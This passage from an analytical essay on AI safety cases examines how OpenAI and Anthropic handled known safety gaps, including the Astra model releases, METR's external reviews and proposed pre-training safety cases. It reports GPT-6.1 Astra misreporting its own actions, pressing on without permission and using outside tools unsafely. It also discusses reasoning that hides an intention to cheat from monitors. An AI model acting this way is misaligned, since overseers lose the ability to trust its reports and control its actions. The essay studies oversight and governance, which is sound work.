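In the story, people knew about a gap, but nothing required them to act on it, and they put the release date first, much as shuttle managers put the launch date ahead of doubts about the O-rings. The story does not establish that better monitoring would have prevented the attack.

It may also be unclear who is responsible for such gaps. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded in July the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

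The gap had a consequence after the attack, when OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) links the need for stronger safeguards to the incident and to early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the most serious level of cyber capability in its safety policy. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company also held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, until it had "more evidence of alignment", meaning evidence that its models do what people intend.

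That condition is an event rather than a date, but OpenAI decided how much evidence would meet it. It restarted the run on 28 August, ten days after announcing the hold, and outsiders couldn't tell whether ten days was long enough.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

Models like Astra write out their reasoning before they act, and their developers can read this "chain of thought" for signs of trouble. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released the model in September with restrictions.

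The main restriction, which limited access to Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, was a response to a different gap. It reduces the harm people could do with Astra, but it doesn't make the reasoning any easier to monitor.

Two other measures came closer. OpenAI wrote on 9 September that it had begun to monitor everything Astra did during a task, including its chains of thought, and that Astra had to pass alignment tests before wider use inside the company. Monitoring everything is sensible, but it can't fully make up for reasoning that reveals less. OpenAI notes that a model is harder to monitor if its reasoning omits an intention to cheat.

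In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, including some who had worked on this gap. In their letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they write that Korbak had been looking for the cause of the drop in monitorability and that Wang had co-led the safety cases programme. The dispute was reportedly about how they had shared information with outsiders, and they say they acted within the company's norms. They urge OpenAI not to pursue developments that make frontier models still harder to monitor while it relies on monitoring for safety.

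OpenAI later proposed requiring developers to address this gap. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's leaders suggested around the end of November that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass an agreed capability level. For the first such level, the criteria would focus on whether people can monitor the model.

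That would be a real deadline, but the proposal does not specify who would enforce it. OpenAI would base the levels partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the numbers are hard to compare between companies and do not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its own figures, but outsiders can't verify them because they come from its internal code.

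### The model that OpenAI did not release

At the end of September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes the explanation that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the Wall Street Journal. Jain said the model was less honest than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, about what it had and had not done, was more inclined to press on without permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

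This is the clearest example of a recorded gap that stopped a frontier developer. OpenAI had until the planned release to close the gap, and it lost the release because it didn't. It hopes to train the same underlying model further, so it still has a reason to fix the problems. Nobody outside OpenAI had to approve or confirm the decision, but a company that gives up a release at its own expense is unlikely to be hiding a bias in its own favour.

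Jain's description of the gap as a regression from the previous model is less reassuring. A developer that mainly checks whether a new model is worse than its predecessor will catch sudden declines but accept any weakness the predecessor already had. Vaughan found the same habit at NASA, where engineers compared each burned O-ring with the last one they had accepted. OpenAI may well also use fixed limits, which would be a better safeguard.

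The decision was also easier than some future ones will be. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it part of the normal course of business, since users would not have liked the model. The decision would be harder for a model that users love but nobody can monitor.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports and their reviewers

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report resembles a safety case. Its section on misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, makes eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. The section also sets out four limitations, including that the models' hidden abilities might be stronger than Anthropic believes and that relevant abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. These limitations are assurance deficits, and a sceptical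 reader can see which claims they threaten. For example, the possibility that hidden abilities are stronger than believed directly threatens the claim that strong ones are unlikely.

The section also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model. The review may well find mistakes, but Claude is a poor substitute for an independent judge of whether Anthropic's models are trustworthy.

It is less clear what a limitation obliges Anthropic to do. In a list of complaints reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the critic Nathan Calvin says that the company's 2026 policy dropped its unilateral commitments to slow or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. If so, a serious limitation can appear in the report without automatically blocking anything. Anthropic did delay the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks, but InfoCom reports that the company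 said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident. Although the delay shows that Anthropic can slow down, it is not evidence that a particular gap forced it to.

Anthropic has done more than most companies to bring in outside reviewers. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. They call their review relatively lightweight because they saw only the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

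METR then looked more deeply at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, with access to extensive private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

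This disagreement is valuable because an outsider saw the private evidence and publicly questioned the author's judgement on a specific point. But it came late. METR published on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date in question, by which time Anthropic had released a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The August report also describes changes to two of the company's risk thresholds, including the one for automated research. A new threshold can be better than the old one, but readers need to know how the models measured against both. Otherwise, a company could close a gap just by changing the threshold.

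Readers also have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He says that publishing the details would have given competitors a guide to speeding up, and he promises a report on where Anthropic stands in relation to its own policy.

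That is a fair reason to redact some of the evidence. The table also helps, because readers who know what is missing can at least give the conclusion less weight. The offshore workers who trusted safety cases they had not read had no comparable table.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's and that METR would publish the results, so future reviewers should see more. Anthropic wants evaluators to have expertise and to be independent, which rules out owning shares in the company they evaluate. If METR finds a serious gap next time, it can embarrass Anthropic by publishing it, but unlike a regulator with the power to refuse approval, it can't stop the company from going ahead.

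### Safety cases before training continues

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI made its most ambitious proposal, that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier run of reinforcement learning continues. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration for now and acknowledges that it is hard to make such a case as rigorous as one for aviation or nuclear power.

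Asking for the safety case before the run continues answers one of Leveson's complaints, because the company hasn't yet finished the system it has to defend. The earlier timing also suits dangers that arise before any release decision, such as the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during testing.

OpenAI's guidelines assign responsibility unusually well. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, explains that the senior people running a training run would be accountable for its safety case and any incidents, including in their performance reviews. Several senior leaders, among them the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the case, and each could veto the run. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority safety alert in time, the affected run would pause automatically. That rule is particularly good because it doesn't depend on anyone having the courage to stop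 the run.

OpenAI also asks for dissents, written as premortems, and for an account of the residual risk. Dissents are useful only if employees feel free to write them. Korbak and colleagues, who are hardly neutral, say that the way OpenAI dismissed them has made their former colleagues afraid to speak. Thezvi would add vetoes for the board and for technical staff, so that the power to stop a run is not held by one level of management.

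The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the proposed guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal use or release. Every leader with a veto works for OpenAI. Several vetoes are better than one, but they add less protection if everyone who holds one wants the model to succeed.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes the company's description of their work as "complementing our safety cases". One of them, Transluce, will examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests and will see safety case documents. Another, Apollo Research, will spend four months assessing four claims. One claim is that people could detect the reasoning behind any attempt by a model to subvert its developers' intentions. That claim is closely related to the gap OpenAI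 admitted in Astra, but the agreement came more than two months after Astra's release.

Apollo will publish its methods and conclusions, along with the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable. Transluce cannot tell the public what it finds about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Thezvi also objects that none of the assessors will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Such a check would be the most useful one for a recorded gap, since a promise to fix something is of little use if nobody later checks whether the company kept it.

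The cases compare as follows on the four features that made the AP1000's issues binding.

| | Owner | Deadline | Consequence | Independent judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak monitoring of tests, before the July attack | Unclear | None that held up the tests | None until after the attack | None |
| Harder-to-monitor reasoning in GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | None that held up the release | More monitoring, but release went ahead | None at release |
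| Deception and overreach in GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Planned release | Release cancelled | None |
| Possible crossing of Anthropic's early warning threshold | Anthropic | None set by METR's review | Public disagreement | METR, which cannot block a model |
| Gaps in a training case under OpenAI's proposal | Senior people running the run | Before the run continues | Any of several leaders can veto | None with a veto |

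None of the recorded gaps has all four features. The case of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a developer can act without an outside judge. But OpenAI released one model with an admitted weakness and held back the next within a month, and outsiders have only the company's account of why the second was worse.

### Whether to publish imperfect cases early

If developers waited until they could write a safety case as rigorous as one for a nuclear reactor, they might not publish one for years. They would still train and release models in the meantime, and outsiders would know less about their reasons for doing so. This is a strong argument for publishing early, even when the case has obvious gaps.

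Recorded gaps can also be useful. Barrett and colleagues could work out how much confidence the cyber case required only because somebody had published a template with its defeaters marked. They found that the case relied on detecting new attacks within a day, which nobody knew how to guarantee, and suggested that researchers study how to make society more resilient to such attacks. The trial with the fictional robotics company similarly built on a safety case that Google DeepMind had published and outsiders had reviewed. In both examples, a published argument let people outside the developer find more missing evidence.

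Learning from early use can help in the same way. When OpenAI's long-running model failed in unexpected ways, the company paused access, built new tests from the failures and improved the monitoring before restoring limited access. The gap prompted these changes before more people depended on the model.

Developers may get used to releasing models with long lists of known gaps. David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI until he resigned, criticises the company for fixing problems only once they emerge. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*, he argues that this approach practically guarantees failures and that losing control of an AI system could cause irreversible harm. Learning from failures works well when a model occasionally deletes the wrong file, but badly when the company can't undo the damage.

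Frequent releases make the problem worse. Suppose a developer releases 12 models a year and accepts gaps that give each a 1% chance of causing a serious accident. Each decision looks reasonable, but the chance of at least one accident in the year is about 11%. Even at 5% per model, the developer would have a 54% chance of a year without an accident, so such a year would be weak evidence of safety, much like the shuttle's 24 successful flights.

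A developer can publish a safety case early without releasing the model early. From the safety case for GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, researchers could learn which tests caught the deception and how bad it had to be before OpenAI stopped. If OpenAI published a version without the sensitive details, outsiders could also compare the next release against it and ask why a model with similar results had passed.
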